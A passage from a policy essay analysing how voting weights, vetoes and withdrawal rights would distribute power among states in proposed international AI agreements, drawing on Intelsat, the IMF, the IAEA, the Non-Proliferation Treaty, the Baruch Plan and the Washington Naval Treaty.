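If all the equity carried votes, the nine founders together would have 67%, only a third of a percentage point above the two-thirds they need. The loss of almost any founder would leave them short unless some later investors voted with them. But companies' shares carry no votes, and the reserved 10% may carry none either, since MacAskill lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership. If the project counts two-thirds of the votes that actually exist, the American share grows:

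| Who holds the other equity | Equity with votes | US share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| Countries buy the 23%; reserved 10% has votes | 100% | 52.0% |
| Countries buy the 23%; reserved 10% has no votes | 90% | 57.8% |
| Companies buy the 23%; reserved 10% has votes | 77% | 67.5% |
| Companies buy the 23%; reserved 10% has no votes | 67% | 77.6% |

Once 22% of the equity has no votes, the United States alone has two-thirds of the remaining votes. It would also start in that position, before anyone had bought any of the 23%. The founders' test would then be the only remaining check on major decisions, but MacAskill's draft treaty, printed as an appendix to the plan, omits that test and requires only two-thirds of the votes. Under that text, the United States could decide everything alone in the last two cases.

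The founders' test greatly changes the power index. In those two cases, a decision passes if the United States and at least five of the other eight founders support it. There are 93 coalitions of founders that meet this condition. The United States is critical to all 93, and each other founder is critical to 35. The American share of power therefore falls from 100% to about 25%, and each of the others has about 9%.

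The 25% figure understates the United States' power, because nothing can pass without its support. Petróczy's calculations for the International Monetary Fund (IMF) have the same problem. At a quota of 85%, the United States has the same index as Japan, although only the United States can block a decision alone.

It also matters which decisions count as major. Members would need the project's permission to train a model outside it with more than 10²⁷ *FLOP* (floating-point operations, a count of the calculations used in training), but the draft doesn't list granting this permission as a major decision. The United States could therefore apparently approve an American company's training run with its ordinary majority, subject to oversight meant to ensure that the model couldn't automate much AI research. Adding these permissions to the list of major decisions would limit American power more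 than cutting its votes from 60% to 52%.

In a footnote to the newsletter edition of Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, MacAskill concedes that the arrangement underrepresents most of the world's population. He argues that the project needs the United States, which wouldn't agree to less influence. That may be right, but giving the United States a majority on ordinary decisions and giving it a veto on major ones are separate concessions, and it might join for the veto alone.

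### A council of two

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) draft a treaty that would be open to all states but governed by an Executive Council that begins with only the United States and China. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation that wants to halt the development of AI far more capable than humans.

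The council acts by consensus, and each of its two member states can veto decisions by the treaty's technical body. On the Banzhaf index, these two states have half the power each and all other parties have none. A third council member would reduce each member's share to a third and add another veto.

The effect of requiring consensus depends on what happens when the United States and China disagree. In some cases, disagreement stops AI development or the spread of equipment. A training run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP anywhere in the world needs written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, so either state could stop one in France or India. Larger runs are banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine. The sale of chipmaking equipment from one party to another also needs the council's consensus.

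In other cases, disagreement protects the state under suspicion. An inspection of a suspected secret site needs consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. As the draft stands, either could also block a formal finding that it had broken the treaty. Other parties have no such protection if the two agree. The draft partly makes up for this blocking power by letting the United States and China run their own verification and by allowing parties to act against a violator without the council's approval.

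Disagreement also leaves the existing rules in place. Scher and colleagues see this as a strength, because neither state can relax the limits alone under short-term pressure. But the veto also prevents either state from tightening them alone, and a fixed limit may weaken over time. They cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability to a third each year. After two years at that rate, a training run at the 10²⁴ limit could produce a capability that once needed nine times as much computation. The draft restricts research to prevent this, but if those restrictions failed, the veto would favour whichever state wanted looser limits.

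In an emergency, the head of the technical body can tighten some limits immediately. The change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it, so a single veto can end it. The draft leaves unclear whether a council member could use its general veto to end the change sooner.

Vetoes for the strongest states may be hard to avoid in any such design. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider agreements in which a secure processor on each AI chip enforces shared rules and states vote on updates. They discuss supermajority voting in which some states have more votes than others, and expect major states to seek enough votes to block changes on their own.

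### What AI votes could be based on

Existing organisations have based votes on capital, financial contributions, trade and use of a service, according to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026). An AI body could base votes on these or on something specific to AI, and each choice favours different states.

Weighting votes by **compute** favours the United States most. On Epoch AI's estimates from earlier, the United States would have 72 votes, China 10 and all other states 18. The United States can decide alone at any quota up to 72. Suppose the other states vote as a bloc. At a quota of 75, the United States needs one partner, and power again splits 60, 20 and 20. At 85, China's power falls to zero, because the United States can pass a decision with the other states but not with China alone. China gets a veto only when the quota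 rises above 90.

Compute votes would also reward states for building the data centres that the agreement is supposed to limit, but they would give a government some reason to declare hidden chips. The weights would need frequent updates, and an update can take votes from a member yet increase its power. Petróczy cites a proof that this can happen in a body with at least seven members.

**Financial contributions** favour rich states, although negotiators can limit how much each one may buy. In MacAskill's plan, China could buy at most the 23% on sale, which is less than the third it would need to block a major decision by itself, even if the reserved 10% carried no votes. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* describes a satellite organisation that based votes on use. In an AI agreement, this would favour countries whose people and firms use AI heavily, whether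 or not they build it.

Weighting votes by **population** would give China and India about 17% or 18% of the votes each and the United States about 4%. That is far below a blocking share, so the United States would have little reason to join. One compromise is to use the square root of population, which would cut China's advantage over the United States from about four to one to about two to one. Petróczy cites work showing that square-root weights are fairest when people within a country have unrelated interests, but that proportional weights can be fairer when their interests align. People in one country would probably share many interests in an AI agreement, which weakens the case for square roots.

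**Chip supply** favours the Netherlands, South Korea, Japan and Taiwan, but it is hard to turn into percentages because a chokepoint's importance has little to do with its size. If advanced chips require Dutch machines, Taiwanese factories and South Korean memory, then each supplier is critical to every group of states that can make them. The Banzhaf index would therefore give these suppliers equal power, which suggests a veto for each rather than a number of votes. MacAskill's plan partly reflects this, since chip suppliers have few votes but count fully in the founders' test. The plan excludes Taiwan, the most important supplier, from the founders because including it would make China less likely to join.

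### Power that the votes leave out

These calculations treat every coalition as equally likely, but allies vote together more often than rivals do. Petróczy describes indices that allow for this by using trade and political ties to estimate which states are likely to cooperate. Even these indices can't show whether a government voted yes because it liked a proposal or because it feared losing access to American chips.

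States with few votes can apply pressure too. If the eight smaller founders in MacAskill's plan shared their 15% equally, the Netherlands would have less than 2% of the votes. But it could threaten to withhold the lithography machines the project depends on. MacAskill lists such threats among the reasons the United States might agree to share control.

The right to leave can matter more than any of the voting rules. Suppose A, B and C adopt a quota of 80, which gives each a third of the power. If the agreement collapsed, A would lose 1, while B and C would lose 5 each. A could demand a change that would make B and C lose 3 each, and threaten to leave if they refused. Either could veto the change, but each would lose 5 if A then left.

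## How weighted voting has worked in international organisations

Forethought's survey of voting structures cites a count of 266 international organisations founded after the Second World War, of which about 45% decided by majority with equal votes, 35% by unanimity and 20% by weighted votes. Weighted votes are usual where members pool money or trade a commodity, while security organisations tend to require unanimity. A joint project to build AI would resemble the organisations that pool money, and an agreement to limit what each state builds would resemble the security organisations.

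### Intelsat

In 1964 the United States was the only country that had launched a communications satellite. Comsat, a private company that Congress had created two years earlier, raised $200 million from investors and ordered its first satellite before it had any foreign partners. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but concluded that they lacked the technology. The United States still agreed to share ownership and control of the global network through a new organisation, Intelsat.

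The UK Treaty Series' *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) sets out Intelsat's original terms, which matched each member's votes to its share of the investment. Negotiators based the shares on forecasts of telephone traffic, and the United States had 61%. (Forethought's history of Intelsat gives 60.1%, but the shares in the treaty add up to 100% only with the higher figure.) Later members could take no more than 17% in total, and the founders' shares would shrink proportionally to make room for them.

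| | Share of votes in 1964 | Share if newcomers took the full 17% |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 61.0% | 50.6% |
| European founders | 30.5% | 25.3% |
| Canada, Australia and Japan | 8.5% | 7.1% |
| Newcomers | 0% | 17.0% |

The United States could therefore pass any ordinary decision alone, although a meeting was valid only if members holding another 8.5% of the votes attended. Fourteen kinds of important decision, including the type of satellite, the budget and large contracts, needed 12.5% beyond the American vote. Canada, Australia and Japan together held only 8.5%, so the United States had to win over at least one European government. If members were still deadlocked after 60 days, the requirement for some of these decisions fell to 8.5%, which the three countries could supply without Europe. Europe could delay such a decision for two months, but could block it permanently only if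 one of the three took its side.

Wider membership threatened Europe's influence more than America's. Under the treaty, the United States needed a fixed 12.5% of the vote beyond its own share to pass an important decision, even as that share fell. If newcomers had held the full 17% available to them, the United States could have passed every important decision with their support and no European votes.

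The United States had several reasons to share control of the satellite network when it could have acted alone. It was behind the Soviet Union in the space race but ahead in communications satellites, and a network that served poor countries as well as rich ones would win it prestige. The likely alternative was a private system run by the telephone company AT&T, which had little commercial reason to serve poor countries. The United States also needed other governments to permit ground stations and to reserve radio frequencies through an international body in which each country had one vote.

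American officials also expected their bargaining power to decline. The US State Department's *Position Paper for the United States Delegation* (1964) said it might be "at its peak" in the system's first years, while the United States had a monopoly on rockets and satellite technology. It predicted that European governments would demand assurances about the permanent organisation in return for letting Comsat manage the temporary one. The United States accepted that exchange, gaining control of the early decisions and promising to renegotiate later, when it expected to be in a weaker position.

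The United States' decision to share control of Intelsat is close to Ikenberry's account of a leader that limits itself before its advantage fades. But foreign governments had put little pressure on it to do so, according to Forethought, and Washington committed itself to an international system before consulting them. Intelsat is therefore good evidence that a dominant state will share control when cooperation itself serves its aims, but weaker evidence that other states can force it to.

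Those states did improve their terms by negotiating together. Comsat wanted to bargain with European governments one at a time, but *Memorandum From the Legal Adviser (Chayes) to the Under Secretary of State* reported in March 1964 that they insisted on bargaining jointly. They gained part-ownership of the network, a return on their investment and free use of inventions made under its contracts. The treaty also promised their industries a share of the work roughly equal to their investment, but only where their bids were as good as anyone else's, which they seldom were. By the early 1970s the United States supplied about 52% of Intelsat's capital, while American firms received about 92% of its spending.

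The promised renegotiation began in 1969. The founders had hoped to have new terms in force by January 1970, but the old ones applied until members agreed on replacements, so delay favoured the United States. The new terms took effect only in February 1973. Under the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971), no governor on the board could cast more than 40% of the votes, however much its country used the system. The board could pass a substantive decision with the support of at least four governors holding two-thirds of the votes, or of all but three governors, regardless of how many votes they held.

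A 40% share could block a decision in a weighted vote, but not when each governor counted equally. On Intelsat's board of twenty, seventeen governors could overrule the United States, so it needed three others on its side to block a decision. It had given up a veto that the earlier treaty guaranteed. But by then Intelsat had chosen the high-orbit satellites that Washington preferred and had achieved global coverage, and Comsat stayed on as manager until 1979.

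The United States also had leverage outside the voting rules, because its allies depended on American rockets. The *Johnson Directive* (1965) committed the government to a single global system and allowed it to withhold space technology from other systems. When France and West Germany asked for help launching their own satellite, Washington insisted that the satellite remain experimental. Such disputes helped persuade European governments to build the Ariane rocket, which first flew in 1979 and ended their dependence. American controls on chip exports give China a similar reason to develop its own supply.

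Intelsat attracted allies and neutral countries, growing from 11 members to more than 100 by 1978, according to the company history COMSAT (1978). It did not attract the main rival, the Soviet Union. *Communication Satellites*, a set of American diplomatic documents, records that Soviet delegates objected to American majority control at a meeting in June 1964. The Americans answered that the country which had pioneered the technology would inevitably have the main influence at first. The Soviet Union stayed out and later set up a much smaller network of its own. China would probably also object to American majority control in MacAskill's plan for an AI project, which gives the United States 52% of the vote.

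The United States depends on other countries to make its AI chips, so its allies have more to bargain with than they did over satellites in 1964. But AI has far greater military uses, which makes sharing it riskier, and private companies own most of the hardware, whereas the US government controlled the rockets. It would also be harder to repeat the bargain in which the United States traded later control for early control, because it would have no reason to do so if it expected its lead in AI to grow. The temporary terms lasted more than eight years, and at its recent rate of growth, AI compute would multiply over ten thousand times in that period.

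### The International Monetary Fund and China's alternative

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to countries that are struggling to pay foreign debts. Members' votes depend mainly on their capital subscriptions, which the Fund calls "quotas". The United States has 16.5% of the votes, according to GlobalCapital's *IMF must rebalance vote shares to avoid division*.

The Congressional Research Service's *The International Monetary Fund* explains that the IMF needs only a simple majority to approve loans and make many other decisions, while major decisions need 70% or 85% of the vote. The United States can't block a loan by itself, but it is the only country that can block an 85% decision on its own. Those decisions include any change to the capital shares, so no reform can reduce American voting power without American consent.

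The United States has kept its veto in the IMF despite a long decline in its voting share. Members raised the highest threshold from 80% to 85% in amendments of 1969 and 1978. The American share has since fallen below 20%, which would not have been enough to block a decision under the old threshold. Calculations that Petróczy cites show that the 85% threshold severely limits the Fund's ability to make decisions, and that the United States loses influence steeply as the required majority rises.

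In 2010 the IMF's members agreed to double its capital and move about six percentage points of the shares to emerging economies. China's share of the votes was to rise from under 4% to about 6%, while the United States would lose only a fraction of a point and keep its veto. The Obama administration helped negotiate the reform and supported it, but the United States could not give its formal consent without Congress, which approved the change only in December 2015. According to the IMF, the accompanying amendment on the executive board came into force on January 26, 2016.

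So the United States held up an agreed reform for five years, even though nobody had outvoted it and it had lost almost nothing. In an AI body, Congress and the president would likewise share the American veto in practice, at least for decisions that needed new laws or money. An American negotiator could promise not to use the veto and still be unable to secure Congress's approval.

Further changes have been just as difficult. *Survival of the International Monetary Fund and Global Economic Cooperation* (2019) reports that the US Treasury said in December 2018 that it opposed another revision. In 2023 members agreed to raise every subscription by half, which left their relative shares unchanged.

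While the 2010 reform was waiting in Congress, China proposed a bank of its own. The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank opened in January 2016 and also weights votes by capital. China has a little over a quarter of the votes, and the most important decisions need three-quarters, so China alone can block them. The United States did not join, but several of its allies did. Forethought puts Britain's share at around 3% and the Netherlands' at around 1%.

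The evidence that the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank was a direct result of Congress's delay in approving IMF quota reform is only circumstantial. The bank finances roads, power stations and other infrastructure, so it competes with the World Bank and the Asian Development Bank more than with the IMF, and China had commercial and diplomatic reasons to want it anyway. Its rules show that China has no objection in principle to weighted votes or to a veto for the largest contributor. China would probably expect a blocking share in an AI agreement too. Votes based on compute would not give it one at any usual majority threshold, so negotiators would have to provide the veto in some other way.

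### Rules that balance two groups

Some environmental funds let groups of countries, but no single country, veto decisions. The Global Environment Facility, which pays for environmental projects in developing countries, normally decides by consensus. If that fails, a decision needs support from 60% of participating countries and from countries that together provided 60% of contributions. A few rich donors can therefore block a proposal, as can a large number of poor recipients, but a donor that has provided less than 40% of contributions can't block one alone.

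Voting power does not depend on contributions in the committee that runs the Montreal Protocol's fund for phasing out ozone-depleting chemicals. The committee has fourteen members, seven from developed countries and seven from developing ones, and each has one vote. When they can't reach consensus, a decision needs two-thirds of the votes and a majority within each group. If everyone votes, that means ten members, including at least four from each group, so any four members of either group can block a proposal. The countries that pay for the fund accepted equal voting power with the countries that receive its money, perhaps because they could still refuse to contribute in the next round.

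How this idea would work for AI depends on how many states are in each group. Suppose one group contains the states that develop frontier models and the other contains everyone else. If the United States and China are the only developers, a majority of their group requires both, so each has a veto. The rule then works much like the council of two in the MIRI draft, except that the rest of the world, as a group, also has a veto. Adding three chip-supplying states to the developers' group would remove both individual vetoes, because the three suppliers could form a majority of the five without either leading power. The rule would then constrain the leading powers more, but it would also give them more reason to stay out.

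The case of the International Seabed Authority, which regulates deep-sea mining, suggests that a favourable voting rule may not be enough to bring in a dominant state. Forethought attributes America's absence to the lack of weighted voting, but states revised the rules in 1994 partly to meet American objections. They guaranteed a council seat to the country with the largest economy and let a majority within any of several interest groups block a decision. The United States Senate still has not approved the underlying treaty.

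### Reserved seats and the Security Council veto

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, gives technically advanced states seats on its 35-member board but no extra votes. Each year the outgoing board designates the ten states most advanced in atomic technology, along with the most advanced state in each region that those ten leave out. In practice, thirteen states keep their seats this way. The agency's other members elect the remaining 22. Every board member has one vote, and most decisions need a simple majority.

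Under this arrangement, the board can change the list without amending the treaty, which is useful for a fast-moving technology. A state that catches up in AI could gain a seat within a year. But the states already on the board decide who counts as advanced, and "most advanced" would be harder to judge in AI than in nuclear power, because it could mean having the most compute, the best model or the widest use.

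A reserved seat on the IAEA's board doesn't protect a powerful state from being outvoted. In June 2025 the board declared Iran in breach of its obligations although Russia and China both voted against. The IAEA can work without a veto because its board has little power to punish anyone. The board can refer a case to the United Nations Security Council, where the strongest states do have a veto.

The UN Security Council has fifteen members, five of them permanent: the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France. A substantive decision needs nine votes and no opposing vote from a permanent member. As Forethought notes, the permanent members insisted on the veto, while other states insisted on the nine-vote requirement, which stops the five from acting without wider support. The charter requires a state to abstain when the council tries to settle a dispute in which that state is involved,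 but not when the council considers sanctions or force. Russia was therefore able to veto a resolution in February 2022 against its own invasion of Ukraine.

The veto helped keep the major powers in the United Nations, whereas the League of Nations never included all of them at once. But it has not stopped them from acting without the Security Council's approval. In 2003 the United States gave up seeking a further resolution on Iraq when it became clear that the council would not pass one, and invaded anyway. An AI agreement that relied on the council to punish violations could not reliably restrain the major powers either.

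### Control without votes

In *Controlling Institutions* (2011), the political scientist Randall Stone argues that a powerful state will accept fewer votes than its strength might seem to justify because organisations run on two sets of rules. Formal rules govern ordinary business and give weaker members a real say, while informal understandings let the leading state take over when its vital interests are at stake. Weaker members tolerate this because they want the leading state to stay, and the leading state uses the privilege sparingly because they could leave if it interfered too often.

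Stone's main evidence comes from the IMF. In a study of post-communist countries, he found that the Fund resumed suspended loans sooner for those that received more American aid. He found a similar pattern among African borrowers with ties to the United States, Britain or France. He also found that countries important to the United States could obtain easier conditions on IMF loans between 1992 and 2002, especially when a financial crisis made them vulnerable.

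Votes alone can't explain this pattern, because the United States' 16.5% share is not enough to pass or block a loan. The United States has other ways to influence the Fund. Its officials talk to IMF staff before a proposal reaches the board, the board seldom takes formal votes, and the US Treasury can offer or withhold extra money in a rescue. During South Korea's crisis in 1997, a senior Treasury official travelled to Seoul while the IMF was negotiating its loan.

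Other researchers dispute how much of this influence is American. Mark Copelovitch (2010) argues that the five largest shareholders direct the IMF together, and that its staff have more freedom when those governments disagree. Scholars who study the organisation from the inside put more weight on the staff's economic beliefs. Lenient treatment also doesn't prove influence, because countries that receive a lot of American aid may be ones whose collapse would hurt many others, and the IMF might treat them leniently even without American pressure. The results are consistent across regions, so they are unlikely to be a coincidence, but a common cause could still explain them.

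Phillip Lipscy, in *Renegotiating the World Order* (2017), gives more importance to formal shares. He argues that they adjust more readily when dissatisfied members have good alternatives to the organisation. China's long effort to gain votes at the IMF also suggests that governments value votes. This is compatible with Stone's theory, in which formal rules decide most matters.

Intelsat fits the theory fairly well. The United States gave up its formal veto in 1973 but still controlled the rockets, and other members had to take account of that until they had their own. In an AI organisation, the equivalent would be control over the data centres, the engineers or the model itself. If the project trained its models in the United States, a two-thirds voting rule would offer foreign members little protection in a crisis unless they also had a physical or technical means to stop a model from running.

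Votes have restrained dominant states mostly on things that members own or pay for together. The United States needed other members' support to approve Intelsat's budgets and contracts, and it can't change the IMF's capital shares without broad support. Votes have done much less to restrain what a dominant state does with its own resources. In August 1971, without consulting the IMF, President Nixon ended the exchange of dollars for gold on which the IMF's currency system depended. The European Union is a partial exception. Its members can pass laws that bind a large state that voted against them, but they also have a common court to enforce those laws, and no member has even a fifth of the EU's population.

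Members of an AI organisation could control a jointly owned data centre much as Intelsat's members controlled their satellites, particularly if several of them had to approve each training run before the chips would work. But if they voted to shut down a private data centre in Texas, they would need the US government to carry out the decision.

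## Unequal obligations in nuclear and naval arms control

Arms control treaties limit weapons that each state builds and keeps for itself, so they resemble a limit on AI development more than Intelsat or the IMF do. The most widely accepted of them, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), is openly unequal. In force since 1970, it lets five states keep nuclear weapons and forbids every other party from acquiring them.

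### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The United States and the Soviet Union drafted most of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*. The text published by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had exploded a nuclear device before January 1, 1967. Only the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China had done so, and no other state can now qualify. India, which first tested a device in 1974, could join only by giving up its weapons. It has stayed out, as have Israel and Pakistan.

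| Article | The five nuclear-weapon states | All other parties |
|---|---|---|
| I and II | Must not give nuclear weapons to anyone or help states without them to make them | Must not make, receive or control nuclear weapons |
| III | Owe no inspections at home | Must accept inspections of all their civilian nuclear material |
| IV | Have a right to civilian nuclear power and must help others develop it if they can | Have the same right and the same duty |
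| VI | Must negotiate "in good faith" to end the arms race and disarm | Have the same duty |
| VIII | Can each veto any amendment | Can veto an amendment only while on the IAEA's board |
| X | May leave on three months' notice | May leave on the same terms |

Article III also bars every party from exporting nuclear material or specialised equipment to a non-nuclear state unless inspectors can monitor its use there. Article V promised cheap nuclear explosions for jobs such as digging canals, an idea that governments later abandoned.

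In the terms used earlier, the treaty was deep for the weak states but shallow for the five nuclear powers, which gave up little that they wanted. To reach agreement with Moscow, the United States dropped a plan for a NATO nuclear fleet that might have given West Germany a share of control. But it could still station its own weapons in allied countries, and neither superpower much wanted other states to get the bomb.

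Weaker states still had reasons to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Each wanted its neighbours to stay without nuclear weapons, and many already had a superpower's protection. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s, and today there are nine. The treaty is not the only reason, because the United States also used its leverage as a protector to make South Korea and Taiwan stop nuclear weapons work in the 1970s.

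### Who has to accept inspectors

Each non-nuclear party must sign a *comprehensive safeguards agreement*, which lets the IAEA check all nuclear material in that state's peaceful activities. As Liou explains in *Legally bound*, the five nuclear-weapon states have made *voluntary offers* instead. Each state gives the IAEA a list of facilities, excluding weapons sites, and the agency chooses which facilities to inspect. ONR's *Voluntary Offer Agreement*, a note from Britain's nuclear regulator, traces these offers to other countries' fear that inspections would put their nuclear industries at a commercial disadvantage.

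For 2024, the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 of the 182 states with comprehensive safeguards agreements. For the five nuclear-weapon states, its conclusion covered only material in the facilities it had selected, and excluded any that the government had withdrawn from inspection, as their voluntary agreements allow.

Even inspections under a comprehensive agreement missed Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme, which inspectors uncovered in 1991 after Iraq lost the Gulf War. The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors access to more places at short notice. The protocol is optional, and about a quarter of the states with comprehensive agreements had not brought it into force by the end of 2024. Some of them object to accepting more inspections while the five nuclear-weapon states accept so few.

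It made sense for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty to focus inspections on states without nuclear weapons, because it was meant to keep more states from acquiring them. An agreement to limit frontier AI would have to start by inspecting the states with the most advanced AI.

### A permanent treaty in return for promises

The superpowers wanted the NPT to last forever. Italy and West Germany objected to renouncing nuclear weapons permanently, so the treaty ran for 25 years, after which a majority of parties would decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for fixed periods. Fixed periods would have given non-nuclear states a regular occasion to demand progress on disarmament.

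In 1995 they gave up that leverage. According to Rauf and Johnson's account of the conference, 174 of the 178 parties approved the indefinite extension without a vote. In return, the conference adopted stronger reviews of the treaty and disarmament goals that included a complete ban on nuclear tests by 1996 and talks on banning the production of material for bombs. It also adopted a resolution calling for a Middle East free of nuclear weapons. Arab states maintain that this resolution was their reason for agreeing, according to UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute.

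Iran's ambassador called the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's renewal a "conditional indefinite extension", according to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group. Rauf and Johnson's description, "interlinked but not conditional", is more accurate, because the extension doesn't end if the promises linked to it fail. Those promises have largely failed. The test ban has never entered into force, talks on bomb material have not begun, and the Middle East has no nuclear-free zone.

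Non-nuclear states may have had little to bargain with. The Arms Control Association's *The NPT in 1995* notes that there was plainly a majority for indefinite extension. Carrying out a threat to let the treaty lapse would also have hurt the non-nuclear states themselves, because their neighbours would have been free to build weapons.

Whether the five have kept their side depends on what Article VI requires. It imposes a duty to negotiate but sets no deadline for disarmament. The International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that states must conclude disarmament negotiations as well as pursue them. In 2017, 122 states voted for a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined. The world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in 1986 to roughly 12,000, and American governments have cited such cuts as proof of good faith. But the United States and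 Russia made most of them for their own reasons as the Cold War ended. The five are now modernising their arsenals, and China is expanding its own, which is hard to reconcile with the article's aim of ending the arms race.

The stronger reviews promised in 1995 have not settled this dispute. The last three review conferences, in 2015, 2022 and 2026, ended without an agreed document. In 2026 delegates disagreed over several parts of the draft. The conference president called a statement that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons "a very important reason" for the failure, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). The United States insisted on keeping the statement, while Iran objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on nuclear sites under inspection.

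### Leaving, or staying under attack

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985. In March 1993, a month after the IAEA demanded special inspections, North Korea gave the required three months' notice that it would leave. The agency's board found the country in breach of its safeguards agreement in April. In June, North Korea suspended its notice one day before the three months ended. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving with immediate effect, arguing that only one day of the notice period remained. The Security Council took no action against the withdrawal. It imposed sanctions in 2006, after North Korea tested a nuclear bomb.

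Article X of the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a party leave if "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests, and each state judges that for itself. A state can therefore gather knowledge and equipment as a member and then leave lawfully. North Korea had already broken the rules when it left, so its exit shows how little the treaty can do about even a poor state that is determined to violate it.

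Iran has so far stayed in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear facilities in June 2025, and Iran has since kept inspectors out of the damaged sites. In September 2026 the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the UN Security Council, with Russia and China opposed, according to Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Both countries can veto council action, so further punishment is unlikely. By November Iranian members of parliament were debating withdrawal from the treaty, as Euronews reported in *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026).

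A non-nuclear state comparing the two cases might conclude that leaving the treaty and building a bomb is safer than remaining under inspection. The comparison is imperfect because North Korea could also threaten Seoul with conventional artillery. But Article VI and the civilian benefits of Article IV are of little use to a government that expects an attack, and the NPT itself contains no promise of protection.

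### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the United States had the world's only atomic bombs, around nine of them, and offered to give them up. Bernard Baruch, its delegate to the UN's new Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity from uranium mining onwards. The controls would take effect in stages, and the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once they worked. States that broke the rules would face punishment, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment.

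Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then work out the controls. The Soviet Union also insisted on keeping the veto.

Either order of inspection and disarmament would have left one side exposed. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have had to reveal its uranium deposits and halt its bomb programme while the United States remained armed. Under Gromyko's, the United States would have disarmed before anyone could check what Soviet laboratories were doing. Even at the end of the process, the two sides would have been unequal, because American scientists would still have known how to build a bomb if the agreement collapsed. Destroying weapons doesn't solve this commitment problem, and deleting an AI model wouldn't solve it either if the developers remembered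 how they had trained it.

The commission approved the plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could go no further without Soviet consent. The vote may also have confirmed Soviet fears, since a country with so few allies had good reason to want a veto.

A better sequence might not have saved the plan. Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945, and his spies had already obtained American designs. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. A follower that expects to catch up within a few years has little reason to accept a permanent halt, even if the leader offers to disarm later.

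### The Washington Naval Treaty

Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the strongest states did scrap weapons they valued. The treaty limited the total tonnage of *capital ships* (battleships and battlecruisers), then the most powerful weapons at sea. Britain and the United States could each have 525,000 tons and Japan 315,000, a ratio of 5:5:3. France and Italy accepted 175,000 each.

A building programme begun in 1916 would have made the US navy the largest in the world, but Congress did not want to pay for it. The US secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened the conference by offering to scrap 30 American ships, built or under construction. The government may have been able to trade away its lead because part of it depended on ships that were not yet finished.

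Japan had wanted 70% of the American tonnage. Its planners believed that an attacking fleet needed to be at least 50% stronger than the defender. With Japan at 70%, the American fleet would be about 43% stronger, too weak to attack with confidence, but with Japan at 60% it would be about 67% stronger. American codebreakers were reading the Japanese delegation's telegrams and learned that Tokyo would settle for 60% if it had to. Japan accepted that figure in exchange for a promise that the United States and Britain would not build new fortifications on most of their western Pacific islands. This would leave an American fleet without a strong base near Japan, partly offsetting its advantage in ships.

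The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 did not provide for inspections. Battleships take years to build and are hard to hide, so the parties relied on published figures and naval attachés to check compliance. Governments mostly kept to the treaty's limit on capital ships but competed in building cruisers, whose number it did not limit. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, limited cruisers as well.

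The ratio became a grievance in Japan. Many naval officers regarded the London terms as a humiliation, and a nationalist shot the prime minister who had accepted them. Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931, left the League of Nations, and then demanded equal limits. Britain and the United States refused. In December 1934, Japan gave the required two years' notice to end the Washington Treaty, which expired on the last day of 1936.

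Japan's withdrawal was lawful. Its government left because it had come to see the limits as a mark of inferiority and an obstacle to expansion. Leaving was probably a mistake in material terms, because American industry could outbuild Japan's by much more than five to three, as the head of Japan's delegation had recognised in 1922. In 1940 Congress approved a 70% expansion of the US Navy, and Japan could not keep up. The fixed ratio had protected Japan, but it was also a yearly public reminder that Japan was the weaker state. If an AI treaty fixed national shares of compute at anything like today's ratio of seven to one between the United States and China, Chinese leaders would face the same objection at home, even if the alternative was to fall further behind.

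### When the superpowers limited themselves

Four conditions might explain why a very strong state limits its own weapons: it is roughly equal to its rival, what it gives up has little military value, it can verify the other side's conduct, and it fears that the weapon will spread. The table applies these conditions to the main American decisions since 1963.

| Decision | Parity? | Low value? | Verifiable? | Fear of spread? |
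|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted partial test ban, 1963 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Renounced biological weapons, 1969 | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes |
| Accepted SALT I and ABM limits, 1972 | Yes | In part | Yes | Little |
| Rejected complete test ban, 1999 | No | Disputed | Mostly | Yes |
| Left ABM Treaty, 2002 | No | No | Yes | Yes, but it favoured leaving |
| Left INF Treaty, 2019 | With Russia only | No | In part | Little |
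| Let New START expire, 2026 | With Russia only | No | Not since 2020 | Little |

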